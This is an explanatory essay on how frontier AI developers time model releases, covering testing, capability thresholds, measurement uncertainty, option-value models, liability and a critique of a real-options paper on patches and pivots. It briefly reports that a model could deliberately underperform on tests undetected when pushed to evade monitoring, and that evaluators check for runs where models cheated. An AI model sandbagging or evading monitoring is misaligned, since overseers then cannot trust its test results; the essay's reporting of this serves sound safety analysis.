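# When to Release a Frontier AI Model: Uncertainty, Rivals and Reputation

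## What does a developer decide when it sets a release date?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each has to decide when people outside the company may use a new one. The release date reported in the news is normally the date of general release, when any ordinary customer can start using the model. This date affects revenue, because a model earns nothing from sales until customers can buy it. It also affects safety, because a model that writes good software can also help someone break into a computer network, and a model that explains laboratory work well may give dangerous information to someone who would misuse it. The company has to choose a date while rivals prepare their own models, and usually before it fully understands what its model can do.

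### From training run to product

Work on a model begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict text from enormous amounts of it. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, so developers train it further into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's published report on a model's testing and behaviour), Anthropic saved snapshots of the model during training and used a "helpful only" version, which had no safeguards, for some of the tests. Before staff could use the model widely, Anthropic reviewed its behaviour for 24 hours, the company's first such review, because it worried that the model could damage the company's systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic later recounted that a limited group of cyber defenders and software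 infrastructure providers got access in April. Ordinary customers did not get a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, until June.

Meanwhile, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both organise these tests around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is High if it significantly widens an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In biology, for example, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, and a Critical model could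 help an expert develop a dangerous new one. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also wants them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

OpenAI's procedure is bureaucratic, and that alone makes it take time. The company starts with automated tests. If the scores pass a preset threshold or the evidence looks thin, it can order "deep dives" with human experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

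A threshold governs safeguards, though, and does not set a release date. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public after its testers found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company said explicitly that its safety policy did not require it to withhold the model.

Outside testers add more weeks. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do unaided, describes one of its evaluations in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It runs a model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, which should take a day. The evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks turn out to be faulty, and people have to check for runs in which the model cheated. A developer can also skip an outside tester. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From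 UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch. The institute could still find problems after launch, but the developer could no longer fix them before the first customers arrived.

A developer may then widen access, starting with chosen partners and going on to sell the model through its own paid apps and a programming interface, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model for a fee. Some developers also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, which anyone can then copy, run privately and retrain. If OpenAI intends to publish a model's weights, its testers are supposed to retrain the model themselves, as an attacker might. Publishing weights matters a good deal for timing because a company can stop further harm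 through a model on its own servers by withdrawing it, but it can't recall weights that other people have already saved.

### One date, several choices

A single launch date can cover different kinds of access to the same model. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable went to the general public with extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos, with looser safeguards, went to vetted people and organisations. Enterprise customers could also use Mythos indirectly, through a product that scans their code for security flaws. The model's release date therefore depends on who the user is and what they want to do with it.

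A developer can keep adjusting which abilities it offers after the release date. When Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards sent risky questions in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch and that the safeguards would catch some legitimate scientific work. By September Anthropic had adjusted the safeguards so that Fable 5.1 triggered fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

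A developer decides separately when to publish information about a model and when to release it. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card without putting the model on general sale, the first time it had done so. OpenAI spread its disclosures about GPT-6 Astra across August and September 2026. It issued a public warning on 7 August. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a document for European regulation, is dated 2 September, and OpenAI launched the model the next day. It then revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) three times by the end of the month, once to correct scores from a misconfigured health test. Customers who read the card on launch day therefore had different evidence from those who read it on 30 September. Rivals and governments also read these documents and can act on them before the model is on sale.

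### Why the developer does not know what it has

Testing often fails to settle what a model can do. A test measures what the model managed under that test's conditions, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because users will later find better tools and better ways of prompting. For example, AISI tested Mythos Preview on simulated computer networks with a limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of text), and reported that its performance was still improving when it reached the limit. The model failed to complete one simulation, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. AISI found that a newer version of the model later completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

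A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model could do this undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not report the model doing so unprompted, but the finding still weakens any argument that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. AISI's other simulation is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. According to The Decoder, an early version of Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the version that partners received finished it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from roughly 11% to 60% for the early version and from 31% to 83% for the later one, so nobody could tell progress from luck on these results alone. The improvement was probably real, since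 Epoch AI, a research organisation, also judged the later version much stronger. Epoch AI also pointed out that some evaluators had tested only the early version and correctly concluded that it was about as good at cyber tasks as a rival's model. A developer that hands over its model early gets results in time to use them, but they may not apply to the version it releases.

METR's measurements have the same weakness at larger scale. METR mainly measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. One cause of the uncertainty is a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) had only 31 tasks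 of eight hours or more, even after doubling its stock. It has since built harder tasks, but models have kept pace, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities were also "getting harder to measure".

The field knows fairly well how fast models improve, but much less about how capable a particular model is, which is what a capability threshold concerns. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The rate at which time horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals.

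Succeeding half the time is also the wrong standard for many safety questions, which depend on rare events. METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, with almost no faulty ones among them. That number fits the statistical rule of thumb that after n trials with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n, which is 1% for 300 trials. To show that a safeguard fails less than once in ten thousand attempts, a developer needs about 30,000 trials with no failures, and the trials have to resemble what real attackers will try.

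Test results are often inconclusive. Mythos Preview reached the maximum score on many of Anthropic's objectively scored tests, so the company relied on noisy trends and on staff impressions that it called "inherently subjective". Anthropic said it was hard to be confident about whether the model could significantly help someone with basic training make a chemical or biological weapon, and it applied strong protections anyway. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range of a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic considered the result inconclusive because the test was too easy and used simulated people. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. A company in this position has to decide how many more weeks of testing its doubt justifies, knowing that the tests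 may not resolve it.

### The value of waiting and the fear of coming second

By delaying a release, a developer can gain from keeping the choice open until it knows more. Economists call this gain the option value of waiting. Suppose a couple wants to buy a house with a damp patch on one wall, and a surveyor can come in ten days. If they sign today and the wall turns out to be rotten, they face a ruinous repair and cannot hand the house back. If they wait, they pay ten more days' rent but can still walk away. Waiting has value only because the survey might change their minds and a signature is hard to undo. If they would buy the house whatever the surveyor found, they should sign now. The same is more or less true if the seller has promised to take the house back at full price. For a developer, running further tests is like waiting for the survey, and publishing a model's weights is like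 signing. A release that the developer can withdraw is closer to buying with the seller's promise, except that withdrawal does not repair harm already done.

A second couple now views the same house and would also like a survey. But each couple can see the other's car outside, so both make an offer that afternoon without having the wall examined. Neither has learned anything new about the damp, but both have moved earlier than they would have alone, to keep the other from buying the house first. Economists call this preemption. It depends on there being only one house. If an identical one stood empty next door, losing the first would matter little, and both couples could wait for the surveyor. Much of the argument over AI release dates is about whether customers are scarce in the same way, that is, whether they stay with the company that reaches them first or switch easily when something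 better arrives.

### What pushes the date

| Force | Which way it pushes | When it pushes hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Later; sooner if only real use can teach | When a pending result could change the decision |
| Lost revenue | Sooner | When the model is ready to sell and demand is high |
| Rivals | Usually sooner | When a comparable launch is close and customers tend to stay put |
| Reputation | Either way | Later if a visible failure is likely; sooner if customers feel shut out |
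| Safeguards | Later | Until protections are good enough |
| Computing capacity | Later, or towards fewer users | When chips are too scarce to serve everyone |
| Governments | Usually later | During a review, or when officials can restrict access |

Several of these forces still matter after launch. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 three days after its public release under a US export-control directive, according to a notice preserved in Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Safeguards also use computing capacity that could otherwise serve paying users. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for its outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Caution can harm a company's reputation as well as protect it. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that OpenAI's staggered rollout of Astra annoyed users enough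 that its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

Pressure from rivals is the hardest influence to document. Under OpenAI's framework, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, does not meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the other company. But that clause concerns safeguards and gives no dates. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as striving to regain the initiative. This is a journalist's plausible reading of OpenAI's motive, but it does not show that OpenAI would have launched on a different day without Anthropic.

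## When does waiting pay if there is no rival?

Even a company with no rivals has reasons to release an AI model early. Testing delays sales, and users may reveal problems that the company's own tests miss. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) weigh these reasons against the danger of releasing a harmful model. They mainly study competition between two firms, but they begin with a single developer, whose choice they reduce to two short formulas.

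### Two periods and one test

The developer has finished a model and does not know whether it is safe. It is unsafe with probability λ (lambda). There are two periods, and amounts in the second count δ (delta) times as much as amounts in the first. A safe model earns a profit of 1 in each period it is on sale, and all other amounts are measured in units of that profit. An unsafe model causes a catastrophe in the period it is released, and the developer then pays a liability of L.

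If the company releases the model in the first period, it knows by the end of that period whether the model is safe. A safe model stays on sale and earns 1 + δ in total. After a catastrophe the company pays L and withdraws the model, which then does no more harm. On average, therefore:

Value of releasing now = (1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

If the company waits, it earns nothing in the first period and tests the model privately. The test catches an unsafe model with probability β (beta) and never raises a false alarm about a safe one. After a bad result the company abandons the model. After a clean result it can release in the second period, when it earns 1 if the model is safe and pays L if the test missed the danger:

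Value of testing first = δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L], or zero if that is negative

The value cannot fall below zero because the company can always decide not to release the model. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being unsafe, a catastrophe would cost the company four times one period's profit, and the two periods count equally (λ = 0.3, L = 4, δ = 1).

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
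| Release now, with the right to withdraw | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 | 0.2 |
| Test first with a good test (β = 0.8) | 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 4 | 0.46 |
| Test first with a poor test (β = 0.3) | 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7 × 4 = −0.14, so never release | 0 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 2 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 4) | −1.0 |

The company should wait if it has the good test, but release at once if it has the poor one. A single period of sales is worth having only if the risk is below 1/(1 + L), or 20%. A clean result on the good test lowers the risk from 30% to about 8%, so the company can release. A clean result on the poor test lowers it only to 23%, which is still too high. The company would not release after the poor test whatever the result, so waiting for it is a waste of time. This conclusion is uncomfortable because it gives the company with the worst tests the strongest reason to try its model out on the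 public.

### Release as an experiment

An immediate release gains 0.2 on average here, even though one period of sales loses 0.5. Two periods would lose 1.0, but if the model turns out to be unsafe, the company can leave the market and avoid losing L a second time, which saves δλL, or 1.2. The company accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the model is safe. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying that the only appropriate way to address AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". In this example he would be right, provided that the company had only the poor test. But the margin is thin, and if L were 5 instead of 4, an immediate release would lose money on average.

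Economists would usually expect a firm in this position to wait. The standard argument comes from real options theory, which treats an investment that a firm can postpone as an option to buy. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* was the first detailed account of the theory. If a firm is unsure of the payoff, cannot get its money back and can still invest later, it should wait until the expected payoff is well above the cost. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) gives a formula for how far above. With the 5% interest rate and 40% volatility in the paper's example, and a cost that stays the same over time, an irreversible investment should be worth about 3.3 times its cost before the firm makes it.

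The same paper also helps explain why an early release can be worthwhile. A firm is readier to invest if it has the option to sell the investment later. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, found that this option generally works against the option to expand later, which discourages investing now. An AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers has both options.

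The other difference is where the information comes from. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) describes a firm that can spend $1 on the first phase of a project that will pay $2.80 when complete. There is an even chance that the firm will then need a second phase costing $4; otherwise the project is finished. The expected cost of the whole project is $3, which is more than the payoff. But the firm can stop if it turns out to need the second phase, so starting is worth 40 cents on average. The firm would learn nothing by waiting, because only doing the work reveals the cost. Pindyck contrasts this with a project that costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability, whatever the firm does. If that project pays $3.20, investing today earns 20 cents, while waiting a year and investing only if the cost falls earns 60 cents on average. A developer's decision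 resembles the first project if only real use can reveal the danger, and the second if the danger will become known whether or not the model is released.

Releasing the model as an experiment makes sense only if the company can withdraw it, which matters most when the weights are published. Without withdrawal, an immediate release is worth −1.0 in the example. Testing first with the good test is still worth 0.46, because a release after testing leaves no later period in which withdrawal would have helped. With the poor test, the company should never release the model if it cannot withdraw it, but should release it immediately if it can.

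### How good does the test have to be?

Choi and colleagues find that testing first can be the best choice only if β is above a cut-off, β* = δ/(1 + δ). The cut-off comes from the case of a model so risky that releasing it now would exactly break even, which means λL = (1 − λ)(1 + δ). Substituting this into the second formula gives δ(1 − λ)[1 − (1 − β)(1 + δ)] as the value of testing first. This is positive only when (1 − β)(1 + δ) is less than 1, that is, when β is greater than δ/(1 + δ).

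In the example, the cut-off β* is 0.5. If β is below the cut-off, the company should either release now or never release, because whenever testing first would earn something, releasing now would earn more. If β is above it, testing first is best in a middle range of risk. With the good test, the company should release at once if the risk λ is below 24%, test first if it is between 24% and 56%, and abandon the model if it is higher. With the poor test, it should release at once if λ is below 33% and otherwise abandon the model. A test that only just beats the cut-off justifies waiting at some levels of risk but not others. When λ is 30%, for example, waiting is justified only if β is above 0.58.

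The cut-off rises with δ, so a company that puts more weight on the future needs a better test before it will wait. If δ were 3, releasing now would be worth 1.6 and using the good test first only 1.38. One reason early release does better is that it shows for certain whether the model is safe, and certainty is worth more when most of the product's life lies ahead. Another is that δ also multiplies the harm in the second period, so a catastrophe that the test misses counts as a loss of 12, compared with 4 for one in the first period. If the loss were 4 in either period, testing first would be worth 1.86 and the company should wait. The finding that patience favours early release therefore depends a good deal on how the harm grows over time.

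### How much should the developer pay for harm?

So far the company has counted only its own profit and liability. Users also gain C from a safe model, on top of the company's profit of 1, and a catastrophe costs society D, of which the company pays L. Society's formulas are the same as the company's, with 1 + C in place of 1 and D in place of L. Dividing them by 1 + C gives the company's formulas with D/(1 + C) in place of L. The company therefore releases when it is best for society, at every level of risk, only if L = D/(1 + C).

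This means a company should not pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose C is 2 and D is 12, so that the right liability is 4, as in the example. If a court made the company pay the full 12, testing first with the good test would be worth −0.02 to the company, and it would abandon a model worth 1.38 to society, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only a third of the benefit. But if D were 60, a liability of 4 would be far too low, because the company would still release after a clean test, at an expected loss to society of 1.5.

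L would be hard to set correctly in practice, because someone would have to estimate both D and C and then establish what the company did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to establish appropriate liability. A penalty on the scale of what OpenAI calls severe harm could also bankrupt a developer long before it had paid in full. For the worst outcomes, then, L is probably too low, which pushes the company towards releasing too soon.

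Disagreement about the risk is another obstacle. Guerreiro and colleagues, who also study a single developer, assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and show that charging them for the harm they cause does not align their incentives with society's. A fine after a disaster has little effect on a developer who thinks the disaster is unlikely. Suppose that L is exactly right at 4 and the good test is available, but the company thinks the risk is 20% and society thinks it is 30%. The company releases at once because 20% is below its 24% limit, but society would have preferred it to test first.

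In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) also finds that partial liability can be best, but for a different party and reason. The paper considers a bank that uses an AI model to find and repair flaws in its software while an attacker looks for the same flaws. Greater liability makes the bank repair faster, but the attacker anticipates this and speeds up too, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents.

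### Does use reveal the harm, or time?

Economists disagree most strongly on this subject about how people find out that a technology is harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that harms become known over time, regardless of how many people use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms can be discovered only through use. Both papers ask the broader question of how fast a whole society should adopt AI, but when one company should launch one model also depends on how harms are discovered.

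Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. On these numbers, the chance that a disaster is coming falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years without one, and to about 3% after forty. Adoption should therefore start slowly, speed up later and take about 40 years to complete.

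If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, complete adoption should take almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster growth can justify slower adoption, though only when the potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. Companies left to themselves adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage.

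Gans uses two periods, as Choi and colleagues do, but lets society choose how widely to adopt AI in the first. If AI is harmful, wider adoption makes it more likely that the harm will show. Gans then compares what society should do with what it would do if it had no way of learning:

| How the harm comes to light | If society can reverse adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists slow down; mild pessimists may adopt a little, to learn |
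| Through laboratory work | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

"Optimists" here are people who would expect AI to do more good than harm even if they could learn nothing further. Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to go slowly belongs in the bottom right of the table, and Choi and colleagues' case for early release belongs in the top left. The papers describe different harms, so they do not really contradict each other. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that if early adoption helps people learn, it may be worth trying the technology in a few sectors first.

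Which assumption fits a frontier model depends on the danger. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when what is tested behaves the same way outside, as with drugs or building materials, and badly when people change their behaviour in response. Laboratory tests can't show whether students will stop making an effort once a chatbot can write their essays. But Anthropic's testers discovered Mythos Preview's hacking abilities before any public release. A single failure involving cyberattacks or biological weapons could do great harm, and developers can learn a good deal about these dangers without exposing the public, so the argument for releasing a model as an experiment is weakest for them.

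### What if the assumptions are wrong?

Choi and colleagues assume that an unsafe model does its harm at once and that the company can then stop it completely. If either assumption is wrong, the experiment quickly loses value. Suppose the company notices and stops the harm in time with probability q, and otherwise leaves the model on sale and incurs L again in the second period. In the example, releasing now is then worth −1.0 + 1.2q, which is positive only if q is above five-sixths. A company that has only the poor test, and would stop the harm in time three times out of four, should therefore not release.

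The value of q is probably lower for some kinds of harm. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for harms whose full extent appears only in the long run, and Acemoglu and Lensman's disasters take decades. A company can withdraw a model within days of its launch, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but cutting off access does not make users go back to what they did before. Secondary schools, in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, might be unable to roll back their use of language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

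The assumption that tests never raise false alarms matters less. If the good test also flagged one safe model in ten as unsafe, testing first would be worth 0.39 instead of 0.46, and the company should still wait. Immediate release would become the better choice only if the false alarm rate reached about 37%. A more serious problem is that real tests rarely give a clear yes or no, as OpenAI found when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. β, the rate at which a test catches unsafe models, is also hard to measure, because a developer would need a set of models already known to be unsafe and would have to hope that the next model resembled them.

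Finally, a company in this set-up can only abandon a model that turns out to be dangerous, whereas real developers usually try to fix it. If the company could repair any danger it found at no cost and in time for the second period, the value of testing first with the good test would rise from 0.46 to 0.70, and that of releasing now from 0.2 to 0.5. Testing first would still be better, but by less, because a company that can repair its model after launch loses less by launching too soon.

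## How can a sequence of releases be modelled as options?

After launching a model, a developer usually repairs it, adjusts it and eventually replaces it, and must decide when to take each step. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) treats this sequence as two options that a company can use repeatedly. One is a patch, a cheap update that the company can easily reverse, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The other is a pivot, a costly move to a new generation of model, which is harder to reverse. Buhai, an economist at Stockholm University, aims to explain why AI companies seem to wait, patch, wait again and then pivot. The paper assumes this pattern and does not count releases to establish it.

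### A hidden index and a publication clock

The company privately watches a number, z, that sums up the technical state and reputation of its product. This number follows a predictable trend with random shocks. Outsiders can't see z and learn about it only when the company publishes a result, such as a benchmark score or a safety report, which is modelled as z plus random error.

The company also decides how often results come out, a control Buhai calls the publication clock. The company sets the average rate, but the exact dates are random, so a company that publishes twice a month on average would still have a month without results about 14% of the time. Publishing costs money, but the company can set the rate to zero at no cost, and outsiders can see when it has done so.

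When a result appears, outsiders average it with their previous estimate of z, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. If their estimate was 50, the result is 70 and they trust the two equally, their new estimate is 60. Between results, their estimate follows the expected trend.

### When the company acts, and how far it moves

The company waits and then jumps because each jump has a fixed cost, an idea much older than Buhai's paper. A shop that pays a flat fee for every delivery lets its stock run down and then orders a lot at once to save on fees. Economists call this an S–s policy, after the two stock levels that define it. Buhai's company does nothing while z stays between two triggers. When z reaches either one, the company pays a fixed cost and immediately moves z to a chosen level between them, which Buhai calls a jump target.

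A hypothetical lab has an index, z, that runs from 0 to 100. When z falls to the lower trigger of 40, the lab pays K1, or $10 million, for a patch that raises z to 55. When z reaches the upper trigger of 90, the lab pays K2, or $100 million, for a pivot that lowers z to 70.

Two conditions fix each trigger. Write V(z) for the value of the lab, in millions of dollars, when the index is at z. Value matching means that at the trigger, waiting and acting are worth the same:

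V(40) = V(55) − K1, or 500 = 510 − 10

If waiting were worth more at 40, the lab would wait longer, and if acting were worth more, it would already have acted. Smooth pasting means that the value of waiting meets the value of acting without a kink. The lab ends up at 55 and pays $10 million wherever it starts, so the value of acting is the same at every z, and the value of waiting must also level off at the trigger:

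V′(40) = 0

V′ is the slope of V. It must be zero at the trigger, because otherwise the lab could gain by moving the trigger slightly. It must also be zero at the target, because a lab that has paid for a patch wants to land where V peaks. The same rules apply to the pivot, with V(90) = V(70) − K2, or 500 = 600 − 100.

Higher fixed costs make the company wait longer before each release and make a larger change when it does release. If testing and preparing each launch became cheaper, releases should become smaller and more frequent. This prediction is the most believable part of the theory, and it doesn't depend on a publication clock or on silence.

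The two-option version has serious problems. At either trigger, the lab is worth $500 million after paying for either a patch or a pivot. Buhai notes that the two options have equal net value, but this means the lab has no reason in the model to patch at the lower trigger and pivot at the upper one. Worse, if a patch could move z to 70, the lab would get there for $10 million and never pay for a pivot. The model needs a limit on how far a patch can move z, and Buhai does not state one.

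Buhai's simplest worked case has no solution. It assumes that profit is the same at every z, which makes V a constant plus two exponential terms. Unless it is flat, such a curve has zero slope at no more than one point, but the theory requires zero slope at both triggers and both targets. The result also makes economic sense, because nobody would pay to move an index that doesn't affect profit. Buhai's theorem that a solution always exists covers this case, so it can't be right as stated. A solution may still exist when profit varies with z in a suitable way.

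The direction of the pivot is also strange. Buyers in the model prefer a higher z, so a lab that pivots at the upper trigger spends $100 million to make its product less attractive to them. Buhai explains this trigger as the point where the company has kept its current architecture for as long as it should, but the paper's discussion of debt describes a company that gets "so bad that it must pivot", which would fit a low z better.

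### Why stop publishing just before a release?

Near a trigger, the company is almost indifferent between acting and waiting. In some models of this kind, a company might then release at random, and a steady flow of news can sustain this behaviour. The company in Buhai's model prevents this by turning off the publication clock in a short window around each trigger. Outsiders' estimate of z then stops jumping and follows its trend, and the company acts exactly when z reaches the trigger. Outsiders know the rule in advance, so they don't take the silence as a sign of bad results.

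The proof relies on silence less than this account suggests. Without using silence, Buhai first shows that either acting or waiting is strictly better everywhere near the trigger except at the trigger itself, which rules out tossing a coin over any range of z. Silence only rules out random behaviour at isolated points, where the index spends no time, so the company gains very little from it.

The model has a further problem with what outsiders learn. In one version, the rule for silence depends on z, so outsiders know that z is close to 40 or 90 as soon as the invented lab stops publishing. Buhai argues that this information becomes negligible as the window narrows. The lab does spend less time in a narrower window, but outsiders learn z more precisely each time it enters one. In the other version, the rule depends on outsiders' own estimate, so they learn nothing new from silence. But releases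 depend on the true z, so silence would not necessarily come just before a release.

### When do buyers adopt?

Buhai gives a more convincing reason for silence in the part of the model about customers. A buyer adopts the product once the public estimate of z passes a cut-off. The buyer's surplus depends on the estimate on the day of adoption, so it can pay to wait while the estimate is rising. The buyer stops waiting when:

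(rise in the estimate per month) × (extra surplus per point) = (monthly discount rate) × (surplus from adopting now)

The left side is the gain from waiting a little longer, and the right side is the loss. Suppose each point of z is worth one unit to the buyer, the price is 50 units, and the estimate moves towards 80 at a rate of 30% of the remaining gap per month. AI models become outdated quickly, so let the discount rate be 10% a month. The cut-off is then 72.5, where both sides equal 2.25, so the buyer waits well past the break-even point of 50.

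Now suppose the estimate has reached 72. Without further news, it will pass the cut-off in less than a week. A good result could bring adoption forward by only those few days, whereas a bad one that lowered the estimate to 66 would delay it by nearly two months, so the lab does better to say nothing. Buhai uses this argument to justify assuming silence near the cut-off, but does not solve for the lab's best publication policy. The argument also implies silence before customers adopt, and adoption may not coincide with a release.

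A buyer has little reason to wait for a better version of a model that runs on the developer's servers, because a company that subscribes today normally gets later improvements too. Waiting makes more sense for a buyer that must rebuild its own software around a particular model.

A year at the invented lab might go like this:

| Time | True index | Outsiders' estimate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
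| January | 60 | 60 | The lab publishes results but releases nothing |
| March | 41 | 50 | After several bad shocks, the lab stops publishing |
| April | 40, then 55 | 51 | The lab pays for a patch and starts publishing again |
| May to August | Rises to 78 | Rises to 71.5 | Good results appear, and the lab releases nothing |
| September | 80 | 72.5 | The lab stays silent for just under two weeks, and buyers adopt |
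| November | 89 | 81 | The lab stops publishing near the upper trigger |
| December | 90, then 70 | 81, then 76 | The lab pays for a pivot, and the next result lowers the estimate |

In the table, the lab releases no new version from May to August but keeps publishing results, while in March and November it publishes nothing. The model's pivot is not much like a real launch, because outsiders learn of a patch or a pivot only through later results. A real developer announces a new generation on the day it goes on sale, often with dozens of test scores.

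### Why can debt distort pivots?

Buhai next supposes that the company has borrowed money. It pays interest until its shareholders choose to default, and then the creditors take over. Without debt, the invented lab pivots at 90, where it pays $100 million for $100 million of extra value. With debt, some of that extra value may go to the creditors, because a stronger company is less likely to default. If the creditors gain $20 million, the shareholders would pay $100 million for a gain of only $80 million. The shareholders would rather put off the pivot, or default and let someone else pay for it.

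A patch need not cause this conflict. If default is remote, the creditors expect the same interest payments with or without the patch, so the shareholders keep the whole gain and patch at the same point as they would without debt. Buhai also requires that new owners could carry out the same patch at no extra cost. But the argument applies only to a company that never gets near a pivot or a default. Buhai acknowledges that outside this region the value of the debt changes with z, so even the timing of patches can shift.

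In the paper, the new owners can carry out the pivot themselves after a default, at some extra cost for taking over an unfamiliar system. Buhai's main result is that debt reduces the company's total value by no more than the expected present value of this takeover cost. If the cost were $30 million and default were two months away, debt would reduce the company's value by at most about $25 million at the invented lab's discount rate.

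The ceiling leaves out a second loss, which a formula in Buhai's appendix includes, from bad decisions that shareholders make before default. If they put off a valuable pivot for a year, the company loses value throughout that year. The ceiling holds only if shareholders run the company just as owners without debt would until default. Since delayed pivots are the distortion that matters here, the paper has not shown that the distortion is small.

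### Five predictions

Buhai turns the theory into five predictions, S1 to S5, about what companies publish. Researchers would test them using only documents that the companies write or control, such as release notes, evaluation reports and security advisories. They would label each document as a patch, a major release or something else.

| Prediction | How to measure it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
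| S1: Companies publish less, and their scores vary less, just before a major release. Both then jump. | Monthly counts of documents and the spread of standardised scores around each release | Flat or rising counts and spread before releases |
| S2: Scores settle at two levels, one after patches and another after major releases. | Statistical tests for two clusters of scores | A single cluster, once researchers have checked the labels |
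| S3: Debt does not change the timing of patches that are easy to reverse. | The rate of patches at companies with more and less debt, among those best able to reverse them | A clear effect of debt on that rate |
| S4: Patches come faster after a major release than before it. | The gaps between patches on either side of a release | The same bunching on both sides |
| S5: The deeper the silence before a release, the more sharply adoption jumps at the cut-off. | Customer uptake just below and above the estimated cut-off | The same jump whatever the depth of the silence |

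The test of S1 doesn't match the theory very well. The theorem concerns very short silences, but the test measures a dip in monthly data. The measure of silence for S5 averages the shortfall over three months. If a lab normally publishes ten documents a month and publishes eight, four and three before a release, its silence has a depth of 50%. Three months of low output could easily result from a normal marketing embargo, or from the documents' writers being busy with the launch. The theory also predicts a silence before patches, but S1 covers only major releases.

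Part of S1 would also come true automatically, because a month with one published score gets a spread of zero and a month with none has no spread to measure. Fewer documents therefore produce less measured variation even if nothing else has changed. Buhai acknowledges this and proposes a second measure based on the timing of documents, but that also shrinks automatically when a company publishes less.

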